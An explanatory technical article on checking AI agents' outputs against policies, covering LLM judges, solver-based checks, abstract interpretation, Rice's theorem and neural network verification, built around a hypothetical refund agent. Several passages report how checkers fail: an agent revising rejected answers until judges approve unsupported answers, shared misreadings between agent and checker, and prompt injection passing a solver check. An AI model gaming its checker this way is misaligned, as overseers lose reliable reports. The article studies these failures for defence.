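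The team tested this on 820 writing tasks, 429 of which came with an output that broke the instruction. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Verifier | Violating outputs approved (of 429) | Compliant outputs rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 347 | 2 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 |
| LLM judge for each constraint, combined by Z3 | 81 | 49 |
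| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

Splitting the instruction accounts for most of the drop in wrong approvals, and the Python checkers account for most of the rest. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words, whereas a one-line program counts them correctly every time. In all 23 remaining wrong approvals, GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checker, and the changed text did satisfy the instruction. This looks fixable, since ordinary code could copy the text instead.

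The design needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, NSVIF approved only 24.5 per cent of the compliant outputs and did worse overall than the plain judge. In 508 of the 820 tasks, GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category. For instance, it might check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

We can infer little about M3 from these results. The only judgement-bound constraints in the test were tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because people disagree about them least. They left out clarity and fluency as too subjective, and "misleading" is surely harder to judge than either. Even so, 12 of the 18 wrong rejections came from misjudged tone or topic.

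A Python checker also cannot show that no text would pass, because it tests only one text at a time. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email address that must contain exactly one "@", have no full stop after it, and end with a full stop. A solver can prove that no such address exists. The shop could also use a solver to find out whether its rules allow the agent any reply at all.

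### Rules written by experts

*RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents RvLLM, a system that relies on an expert to write its rules, whereas Amazon's system takes them from a document. The expert defines each term in plain language, such as "a person x is in some part of railway premises", and connects the terms with if-then rules. A language model reads a text and marks each term as true, false or unknown for every person or object in it. RvLLM then applies any rule whose conditions are all true, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows or two facts contradict each other. This procedure, called forward chaining, is simpler and less expressive than SMT solving.

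Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on Singapore's railway regulations. A research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations, including the ban on chewing gum. Language models then looked for violations in 304 short stories, 280 of which contained one. GPT-4.1 found 57.7 per cent of the violations alone and 81.1 per cent with RvLLM, while Gemini 2.0 Flash found 37.0 per cent alone and 87.2 per cent with it. Adding RvLLM could not lower these figures, because a violation counted as found if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. False alarms also increased for Gemini, and the share of harmless stories it correctly cleared fell from 100 to 82.6 per cent. That share is a rough estimate because the test included only 24 harmless stories.

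Another experiment used RvLLM to check whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, if a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, it should also answer that 151.2 is greater than 152, because multiplying both numbers by 10 preserves their order. RvLLM prompts the model with the second comparison, and a "no" reveals the mistake. Across 100 questions per model, RvLLM caught nearly all wrong comparisons, but with Qwen 2.5 7B it failed on every question because that model could not extract the facts.

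Extraction also limited the results on school-level inequality problems. With the same rules and solutions, RvLLM caught 12 of the 23 wrong solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B when DeepSeek-V3 extracted the facts, and 5 when Qwen 2.5 32B did.

### How reliable LLM judges are

The shop needs a human or AI judge for M3, however it handles the other mandates. In measurements so far, an LLM judge's reliability has depended heavily on the task, the prompt and the model. In the writing test, an optimised prompt made GPT-4.1 approve far fewer bad outputs but reject far more good ones. In Amazon's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved few wrong answers but rejected nearly two thirds of the correct ones.

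The strongest models do very well when the question is already precise. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares an SMT solver with two LLM judges on 832 small sets of synthetic clinical rules. In one kind of set, a high-priority rule brings back a drug that a safety rule has blocked. The judges had to decide whether a safety property held for every possible patient. One judge, a frontier model, made no mistakes, matching the solver. The other, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, made 17, including 6 where it declared an unsafe set of rules safe. Three physicians voted on 30 of the sets and missed 4 of the 20 violations.

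The solver was still much faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per item against nearly 6 seconds for the frontier model judge. Each of its results was also either a proof covering every input or a concrete counterexample. The judge's 832 correct verdicts are strong evidence that it will get the next one right, but they don't prove any particular verdict. Neither the solver nor the judge had to interpret a customer's message, so the result doesn't carry over directly to free text.

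A judge should also give the same verdict when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests this with judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions. The tests varied only the policy. Some changed its structure but kept its requirements, while others changed the requirements. The judges reacted about as strongly to the changes in structure as to the changes in requirements.

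This complicates using a judge to measure compliance. If the shop rewords its policy document without changing the meaning and the approval rate drops, the agent's behavior may not have changed. One precaution is to run the judge with several paraphrases of M3 and treat disagreement as "undecided". That would catch unstable verdicts, but not a mistake that the judge makes under every paraphrase.

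### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's replies are wrong and the checker misses 5 per cent of wrong replies. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 0.5 per cent of all replies are wrong and approved. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a misreading that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and 5 per cent of the others, so 5.25 per cent of all replies are wrong and approved, about ten times as many. The checker's usefulness therefore depends on how often it misses the errors this particular agent makes, which can be very different from how often it misses errors on a benchmark. An and colleagues made their wrong answers by mechanically editing correct ones, and they note that these may not resemble the errors that language models make in practice.

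A solver does not protect against a misreading shared by the agent and the model that translates the policy. Under the airline policy in the case study, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. If the airline intends to exclude them, but the agent and the translating model both assume that they qualify, the solver will prove the wrong answer Valid.

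Amazon's results show roughly how much translators' errors overlap. One translator approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8 per cent. If three translators made such mistakes independently, all three would be wrong together about 0.01 per cent of the time, and one would expect no wrong approvals among the 558 answers. In the test, all three approved ten wrong answers. This is presumably partly because they work with the same extracted rules, so an error in those rules affects every translation, and adding translators would not fix it. Voting helped the LLM judge even less. Requiring three agreeing votes instead of one reduced its wrong approvals from 35 to 30.

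Repeated revision adds to the problem, because an agent that keeps rewriting until it passes will tend to find wording the judge accepts, whether or not the answer is right. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 revised each rejected answer until the verifier under test accepted it, up to ten times. The data included 14 questions that the source documents do not answer, so a careful verifier should reject any definite answer to them. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also the judge, it eventually approved answers to all 14. A vote of three judges approved 9, and Automated Reasoning checks approved 1. Using the same model to revise and judge cannot be the whole explanation, because two differently designed LLM-based checks also approved all 14.

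Using a different model as the checker should help somewhat. Taking facts from a source that the agent did not produce is safer still. For instance, the shop can read the purchase date from its order database, so that a misread message cannot distort the result. It can also collect mistakes the agent has made and measure how many the checker catches.

### What the solver has proved

When the solver returns "Valid", it has proved that C follows from M and P. The proof does not check whether M matches the policy, which is the translation problem from the previous section. A language model also wrote P and C, and the proof does not check that step either. The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also separates translation from proof, and advises users who get an unexpected result to look for the fault in the translation.

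The ten wrong approvals in Amazon's test happened even though the solver's mathematics is sound. *Position* (2026), which favors pairing neural networks with symbolic checkers, argues that the combination is still sound and that certainty becomes probability only when the final check is itself a learned judge. It cites a system that solves formal mathematics problems in Lean, where the theorem is fixed beforehand and the model supplies only the proof. To check an agent's reply to a customer, the model must also write the statement to be proved. If it misstates the reply, the solver proves something the agent never claimed.

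A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was correct, either. If the model had recorded months = 12 for the kettle, the verdict would have been the same, but a similar error on a purchase from 23 months ago would reverse the verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions work on detecting incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Anyone testing a verifier should therefore compare the extracted values with the text as well as checking the verdicts.

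The premises can also be false. The solver takes months = 10 from the customer's message and cannot detect a mistake or a lie. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the product validates manipulated input as it stands and does not protect against prompt injection, which is text written to take control of a model. It also warns that "Valid" covers only what the variables can express. For example, if a student plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note and no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may approve the plan. The product lists the parts it could not translate but does not block replies, so the application has to read that list and act on it.

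The voucher reply from the previous section may mislead, although both of its sentences are true. A solver would accept it too, correctly returning "Valid" if the shop's rules included both facts.

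## How abstract interpretation covers all behaviours at once

Checking one reply doesn't show whether the next one will be acceptable, but for some parts of the system the shop can check all behaviours at once. The refund agent pays customers by calling a payment tool, which is ordinary program code. Abstract interpretation can run that code once on a description that covers every possible request and produce a description that covers every possible payout.

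*Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85, which comes to €75.60. A shopper who rounds these prices up to €10, €40, €25 and €5 gets €80 with much less effort. She then knows that €80 is enough to pay the bill, but she can't tell from the rounded sum whether €78 is enough, although it is.

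### Sets, descriptions and the maps between them

In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) gave such estimates a mathematical theory and argued that it unified program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The theory distinguishes the values a program can produce from the descriptions an analyser stores.

Suppose a variable can take the values S = {3, 7, 12}. Real sets of this kind are often too large to list, so an analyser might store only an interval. Two maps connect sets and intervals:

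- The *abstraction map* α turns a set into its tightest description. Here α(S) = [3, 12], the smallest and largest values in S.
- The *concretization map* γ turns a description back into the set of all values it allows. γ([3, 12]) contains every number from 3 to 12.

Going from S to [3, 12] and back adds values such as 5, which the variable never takes. It never removes any.

Descriptions also have an order. A ⊑ B means that A is at least as precise as B, so [3, 12] ⊑ [0, 20]. The maps α and γ form a *Galois connection* if, for every set S and description A,

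α(S) ⊑ A exactly when S ⊆ γ(A).

The right-hand side means that A covers all of S. The condition makes α(S) the best description of S, because any other description that covers S is at least as loose. Some abstract domains have no best descriptions. For example, if the descriptions are polygons, no polygon is the tightest around a disc, because cutting off a corner always gives a tighter one. Designers of such domains use γ alone, which is enough for soundness.

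### A capped refund

Every instruction in the program needs a counterpart that works on descriptions, called a *transfer function*. Miné, in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, states what makes one sound. If F is what the instruction does to a set of values and F♯ is its transfer function, then for every description X

F(γ(X)) ⊆ γ(F♯(X)).

F♯(X) must allow every result that the real instruction can produce from the values X allows, though it may also allow results that never occur. If each transfer function meets this condition, any sequence of them does too, so an analyser can work through a program one instruction at a time.

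For intervals, the rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

Subtraction pairs the smallest first number with the largest second number, because that gives the smallest possible difference.

Suppose customers can request between 0 and 500 euros. The payment tool pays at most 200 of this without approval and then adds return postage of between 0 and 20 euros. In the code, the cap is a test with two branches. If the amount is above 200, the tool sets the payout to 200, so the interval is [200, 200]. Otherwise it pays the requested amount, which lies in [0, 200]. Where the branches meet again, the analyser merges their intervals with a join:

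[a, b] ⊔ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)].

This gives [0, 200], and adding the postage gives [0, 200] + [0, 20] = [0, 220]. Testing every combination of amount and postage in whole cents would take about 100 million runs.

Under M1, the payout must stay within [0, 200] unless a manager approves it. The interval [0, 220] does not fit, so the verifier returns "undecided". It cannot return "violates" on this evidence alone, because the values above 200 might be ones that the over-estimate added. In this case they are real. A request for 250 euros with 15 euros of postage leads to a payout of 215. If the programmer moves the cap so that it applies after the postage, the analyser computes [0, 500] + [0, 20] = [0, 520] and then caps this to [0, 200]. The verdict is now "complies", and it holds for every request. (The shop could also decide that postage isn't part of the refund, in which case the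 original code was fine.)

### False alarms from lost relations

Suppose the tool also grants a goodwill credit x of between 0 and 10 euros. It copies x into the accounts as y and then computes x − y to check that the books balance. The difference is always 0. But the analyser has stored only that x is in [0, 10] and that y is in [0, 10], so it computes

[0, 10] − [0, 10] = [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10].

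If the specification requires a difference of 0, the verifier returns "undecided" for correct code, which is a false alarm. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (Monniaux, 2010) uses nearly the same program to show that composing instructions can lose precision. The transfer function for each instruction is the best that intervals allow, but the two together do not produce the best interval, [0, 0], because the analyser lost the fact that x and y are equal.

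A *relational* domain can store such facts. Octagons, for example, describe values with inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Together, x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0 mean that x equals y, so the difference must be 0. Polyhedra allow any linear inequality between any number of variables, which makes them more precise but requires much more computation. A remedy from Miné requires less computation. The analyser records that y is a copy of x, replaces x − y with x − x, and simplifies this to 0 before it uses any intervals.

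The choice of domain can matter even when the fact to prove is simple. Miné's *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* has an example in which a program starts at position 0 and takes five random steps of +1 or −1. It ends at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. Interval analysis finds no bounds on the final position because it cannot connect the position with the number of steps. Polyhedra give the range from −5 to 5, and a domain that tracks remainders shows that the position is odd. Together, they give exactly the six possible positions.

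Joins lose information too. Monniaux considers a program that sets x to 1 or to −1, depending on a test, and then sets x to 2 if x equals 0. The last assignment never runs. But the join of [1, 1] and [−1, −1] is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the analyser has to treat the last assignment as reachable and ends up with [−1, 2]. Octagons and polyhedra don't help, because they also include the values between −1 and 1. An analyser can avoid the problem by following each path separately, but the number of paths can double with every test.

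The verdict depends on how the code is written. Miné notes that even very simple rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged can drastically affect the quality of the analysis. LLM judges are similarly sensitive to how a policy is worded. With a sound analyser, though, a rewrite can turn "complies" into "undecided" but can never produce a wrong "complies".

### Loops, widening and narrowing

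A loop may run any number of times, so the analyser needs one description that is valid for every pass. Suppose the tool works through a queue of 100 refunds. It sets a counter i to 0 and adds 1 as long as i is below 100. The values i can have at the start of a pass form the smallest set that contains 0 and gains nothing new from another pass. Mathematicians call this set the *least fixpoint* of the loop.

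The analyser could compute [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on until the interval stops growing. That would take 100 rounds here and might never end for other loops. *Widening*, written ∇, forces the sequence to stop by comparing two successive intervals and guessing where they are heading. Miné gives the usual rule for [a, b] ∇ [c, d]:

- The lower bound stays at a if a ≤ c. Otherwise it becomes −∞.
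- The upper bound stays at b if b ≥ d. Otherwise it becomes +∞.

Each bound can jump only once, so the sequence soon stops changing. The widened interval may be far too large, so a second phase, *narrowing*, tries to shrink it by running the loop again from there.

| Step | Interval for i | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | The tool sets i to 0. |
| One pass | [0, 1] | The pass gives [1, 1], and the join adds the starting value. |
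| Widening | [0, ∞) | The upper bound grew from 0 to 1. |
| Check | [0, ∞) | The test i < 100 leaves [0, 99], and adding 1 gives [1, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so nothing new appears. |
| Narrowing | [0, 100] | The analyser joins [1, 100] with the starting value and keeps the result. |

Another pass from [0, 100] gives [0, 100] again, so the analyser stops. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, and the interval shows that i is at most 100, so i is exactly 100 when the loop ends.

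Narrowing doesn't always work. In an example from Monniaux, a program stores data in a ring of ten slots. In some passes it moves to the next slot, returning to slot 0 after slot 9, and in others it does nothing. Widening gives [0, ∞) for the slot number. Because a pass may leave the number unchanged, running the loop from [0, ∞) gives [0, ∞) again, and the analyser never recovers the true range of 0 to 9. Analysers usually work around this by collecting the constants that the code compares the variable with and trying those before jumping to infinity. Here the analyser would try 9 and find that [0, 9] is stable. This fails if the program computes the size of the ring instead of stating it.

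### Domains without numbers

The method doesn't require numbers. An abstract domain needs descriptions with an order, a map γ that gives them meaning, sound transfer functions and a join. It also needs a widening if descriptions can keep growing forever. Monniaux mentions a domain for yes-or-no variables that has three descriptions: "is 0", "is 1" and "can be 0 or 1".

For M1, the shop could use the descriptions "approved", "not approved" and "either" for each refund. If a manager approves the refund in one branch of the code but not in the other, the join is "either", and the verifier cannot confirm that a large payout after the branches merge complies. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot, 2021) gives a much harder example from operating systems, in which the analyser must prove that several lists of tasks stored in the same block of memory never get mixed up.

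### Astrée

The best-known industrial success of abstract interpretation is Astrée, an analyser for C programs that a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it automatically proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array, or computing a number too large to store. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée later analysed the flight control code of the larger Airbus A380 in 14 hours without a false alarm. AbsInt, the company that sells the tool, says that in 2008 Astrée also proved the absence of run-time errors in a version of the software that docked a European cargo spacecraft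 with the International Space Station.

Eliminating false alarms was a large part of the achievement. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers usually raise false alarms on 10 to 20 per cent of a program's basic operations. Even at 1 per cent, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to examine each one. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the small number Astrée first produced had to be reduced to zero.

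The team managed this by specialising. Astrée handles C programs that don't use recursion (functions that call themselves) or request memory while running, which suits flight control software. When a type of calculation caused false alarms, the team could add an abstract domain for it. For instance, flight control programs often smooth sensor readings with digital filters, which feed earlier results back into later ones. Astrée has a domain of ellipses that closely approximates the resulting values.

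It also helped that the C standard defines which operations are errors, so the team didn't have to settle the meaning of a word like "misleading". The proof shows only that the aircraft's software never performs any of these operations, not that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot.

### Rice's theorem

An analyser like this cannot be precise for all programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide any property that depends only on what a program does, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

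M1 shows why no such procedure can exist. Suppose an algorithm D could always decide correctly whether a payment tool complies with M1. For any program Q, we can build a tool that first runs Q in isolation, ignores the result, and then pays out 500 euros without approval. This tool violates M1 exactly when Q eventually finishes, so by checking the tool, D would also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program, so D cannot exist.

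The theorem is about a single algorithm that has to handle every program. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as the interval analysis did for the repaired payment tool. According to Cousot, it follows that any automatic proof method must fail on infinitely many programs. But those need not be the programs anyone wants to verify. École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation* notes that tools with few or no false alarms exist for specific families of programs and properties.

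Abstract interpretation gets round the theorem by giving up completeness. Monniaux explains that an analyser can instead limit itself to programs with bounded memory, to a restricted programming language, or to a bounded number of steps, such as the first 10,000.

All real computers have bounded memory, so most properties of real programs are decidable in principle. But checking every possible state one by one is infeasible, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

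### A claimed trilemma for alignment

The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems. Its verifier receives a whole system and returns either "aligned" or "unaligned". Alignment is a mathematically defined score that depends on what the system does on all inputs. Agarwal claims that no such verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

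A verifier can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Interval methods on a limited region of inputs are sound and fast but leave some aligned systems uncertified. A verifier that always answers "aligned" is fast and complete but unsound.

Agarwal gives two arguments that achieving all three is impossible. The computational argument uses the known result that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete even for simple specifications, so unless P = NP, no exact method is fast on every network. For systems that can simulate any program, Rice's theorem rules out any exact method.

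The statistical argument is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them even though only one is aligned. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If the verifier tries no input in that range, it gets the same outputs from both and must return the same verdict. A sound verifier must then reject both, including the aligned one. Trying more inputs doesn't remove the problem, because n inputs always leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere.

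This is correct for a verifier that can only feed inputs to the system and look at the outputs. But by Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast on this example without trying any inputs. The proof assumes that a verifier that makes few queries has no information except the answers. That assumption fails for a verifier that reads a network's weights, as abstract interpretation does.

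Agarwal illustrates the difference with a small network of two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval analysis certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region. Each box contains infinitely many inputs, so a finite computation did certify infinitely many cases. For the whole square, the analysis could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002, so the verifier returned no certificate. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical argument predicts. A likelier explanation is that the intervals lost relations between neurons, just as they lost the relation between x and y in the goodwill credit. The property may also be false somewhere in the square, because the trained network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.

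The trilemma still holds, because the computational argument is enough to establish it. That argument is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Agarwal also states the result for every non-trivial alignment property, but the NP-completeness result cited for ordinary networks concerns linear specifications.

For deployed language models, the claim is weaker than the preprint's title suggests. Agarwal acknowledges that a model with a finite context window and finite numerical precision cannot simulate every program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it and only the computational difficulty remains. A finite context also undermines the statistical argument in its literal form, which requires that for any finite set of inputs, two systems can agree on the whole set and still differ in alignment. Such a model has only finitely many possible prompts,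 and two systems that agree on all of them have the same alignment score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so testing them all would settle the question in principle but is impossible in practice. Rice's theorem could apply again to an agent that can write files and read them back without limit, since it may have unbounded memory.

Useful guarantees are still possible. A verifier that may return "undecided" can be both sound and fast, as Astrée is, but its practical value depends on how often it returns that result on the systems people care about. Agarwal sensibly advises developers to specify which of the three properties a safety claim gives up and which inputs it covers.

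### One finished output is easier

Rice's theorem applies to programs, and a finished reply or log is data. If the specification is a test that always terminates, running it once on the output determines whether that output complies. This works for M1 on a finished log. It doesn't work for M3 because M3 has no such test, which is a separate problem from Rice's theorem.

The check can still be undecidable if the specification language is too expressive. A solver can always decide a formula whose variables are all true or false, but if the rules can multiply unknown whole numbers, no algorithm can decide every formula. The check can also be undecidable when the output is itself a program. If the agent writes a script to process refunds, counting its lines is easy, but deciding whether it would ever overpay is the kind of question Rice's theorem covers.

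M1 is what Urban calls a safety property, meaning that a single finite run can prove a violation. Cousot notes that monitoring, which examines one execution at a time, cannot accurately handle properties about what depends on what, and M2 is partly such a property. Suppose a customer asks whether anyone else at her address has returned a kettle, and the agent answers "No". The reply contains no name, address or order number. But if the agent would have answered "Yes" had her neighbour's record been different, the reply reveals something about the neighbour. To detect this from replies alone, a verifier has to compare two runs that differ only in the neighbour's data.

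## Numerical domains applied to neural networks

A programmer wrote the shop's payment tool, so an analyser can follow the meaning of its tests and branches. The fraud scorer, the small network that decides which refund requests to block, consists of thousands of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do. The network is still a program, so abstract interpretation can run it on a whole region of requests, as it did with the payment tool.

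Such a proof can cover only some properties. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, recalls that Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program computed factorials correctly. Nobody can prove in the same way that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. People train networks for exactly such tasks. They can define narrower properties, for example that a small change to a picture leaves the answer the same, or that a robot never exceeds a speed limit. These properties relate to "recognises cats" roughly as N1 to N3 relate to M3.

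### From an input region to an output condition

Most networks alternate between affine steps and activation steps. An affine step computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. An activation step then applies a fixed function to each sum, very commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The specification consists of an input region, usually an interval for each input, and a condition on the output. The verifier computes bounds on the values in the first layer, uses them to compute bounds on the second, and continues until it reaches the output. If every output within the final bounds meets the condition, the verdict is "complies". If not, the verdict is "undecided" unless the verifier finds a concrete input that breaks the condition.

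Networks rarely need widening because they rarely have loops. Even a recurrent network reading a text repeats its loop only once per word, so a verifier can write out all the passes in advance. But networks have many activation steps, and Singh and colleagues explain that this makes octagons and general polyhedra, which work well for ordinary programs, a poor fit. Researchers have therefore designed new domains, some of which scale to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers.

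### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Suppose the fraud scorer has only two inputs, x1 and x2, which stand for the amount requested and the number of earlier refunds. Both are rescaled to lie in [−1, 1]. The score is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The shop blocks any request that scores above 2.5 and wants a proof that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in this region. Here h1 denotes x1 + x2 and h2 denotes x1 − x2.

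With intervals, h1 and h2 both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so each term lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. The verdict is "undecided". A score of 4 would need h1 and h2 to both equal 2, but h1 equals 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and then h2 is 0. As with the goodwill credit, the intervals don't record that both values depend on the same inputs.

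A *zonotope* keeps track of such dependencies. It describes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Here x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2. Affine steps lose nothing in this domain, but ReLU is not affine and needs an approximation. If z can be negative or positive, ReLU(z) lies in the band between λz and λz − λl, where λ = u/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, the band runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1. The zonotope covers it with a new noise term for each ReLU:

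ReLU(h1) = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

ReLU(h2) = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

The e2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than with intervals, but the lower bound is worse, since a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the better bound on each side.

CROWN, a method from 2018, and DeepPoly, a domain from 2019, give each neuron one linear function as an upper bound and another as a lower bound. If l < 0 < u, the upper bound on a ReLU is

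ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the graph only bends upwards, the line is never below it. The lower bound is ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which holds for any α from 0 to 1. No approximation is needed when z cannot change sign, because ReLU(z) is then either z or 0 throughout.

In the example, the upper bound becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting h1 and h2 for z gives

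y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each value with a linear bound in terms of the layer before, until only the inputs are left. To find an upper bound on the output, it uses a value's upper bound if the value's weight is positive and its lower bound if the weight is negative. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The verifier can also adjust α for each neuron to get the best final bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 editions of VNN-COMP, does this with gradient ascent, which is much like the procedure used to train networks.

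A bound of 3 is still too high for the shop. At x1 = x2 = 1, for example, h2 is 0, so ReLU(h2) is 0, but the upper line allows it to be 1. Lowering that line would make it unsound when h2 is considered on its own, which is a case of the convex barrier, so the verifier needs another way to tighten the bound.

### Branch and bound

If the verifier knows the signs of h1 and h2, both ReLUs become linear and the approximation disappears. There are four cases:

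| Sign of x1 + x2 | Sign of x1 − x2 | Score y | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or 0 | positive or 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| positive or 0 | negative or 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| negative or 0 | positive or 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| negative or 0 | negative or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the scorer reaches at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, among other points. Of the methods so far, only splitting proves that y is at most 2.5. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, and zonotopes and linear bounds give 3.

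A network with n ReLUs that can change sign may have 2ⁿ cases, far too many to list. *Branch and bound* tries to avoid most of them. It first computes bounds for the whole region. If these aren't good enough, it splits on the sign of one ReLU, computes new bounds for each half, and drops any half that already complies. In the example, suppose it splits on h1. If h1 is at most 0, the first ReLU is 0 and

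y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2,

so this half needs no further work. If h1 is at least 0, the bound is x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this half on h2 and gets the first two rows of the table. It has proved the property with three cases instead of four. The saving is tiny here, but in a large network each early success can remove an enormous number of cases.

The verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x1 into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], the linear bounds on y are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, and all three pieces comply. This suits networks with few inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

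If the shop had asked for y ≤ 1.5, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, and a verifier that also tries concrete inputs would eventually have found a counterexample such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0. With exact arithmetic, splitting on signs always leads to a definite answer for ReLU networks, but it may take too long to be practical.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. In verification, the conditions usually describe a violation of the property, so the property is proved if no input satisfies them.

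One claim is that every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, the evidence can be a list of which ReLUs are positive. Once these signs are fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can find the input in polynomial time.

The other claim is that the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, the question that SAT solvers answer. The proof turns a formula with true-or-false variables into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A condition such as "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for such inputs it equals 1 exactly when every condition holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could make the first output 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the second output adds up ReLU(x)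 − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. This sum is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier. One such network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) sign patterns, but current tools settle questions about it within two minutes. For many input regions, most ReLUs cannot change sign, so the tools don't need to split them into separate cases.

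How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark generator, Relusplitter, that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it with more ReLUs whose input can change sign, without changing the function it computes. Miné observed that ordinary program analysis is also sensitive to how a program is written.

### Robustness and collision avoidance

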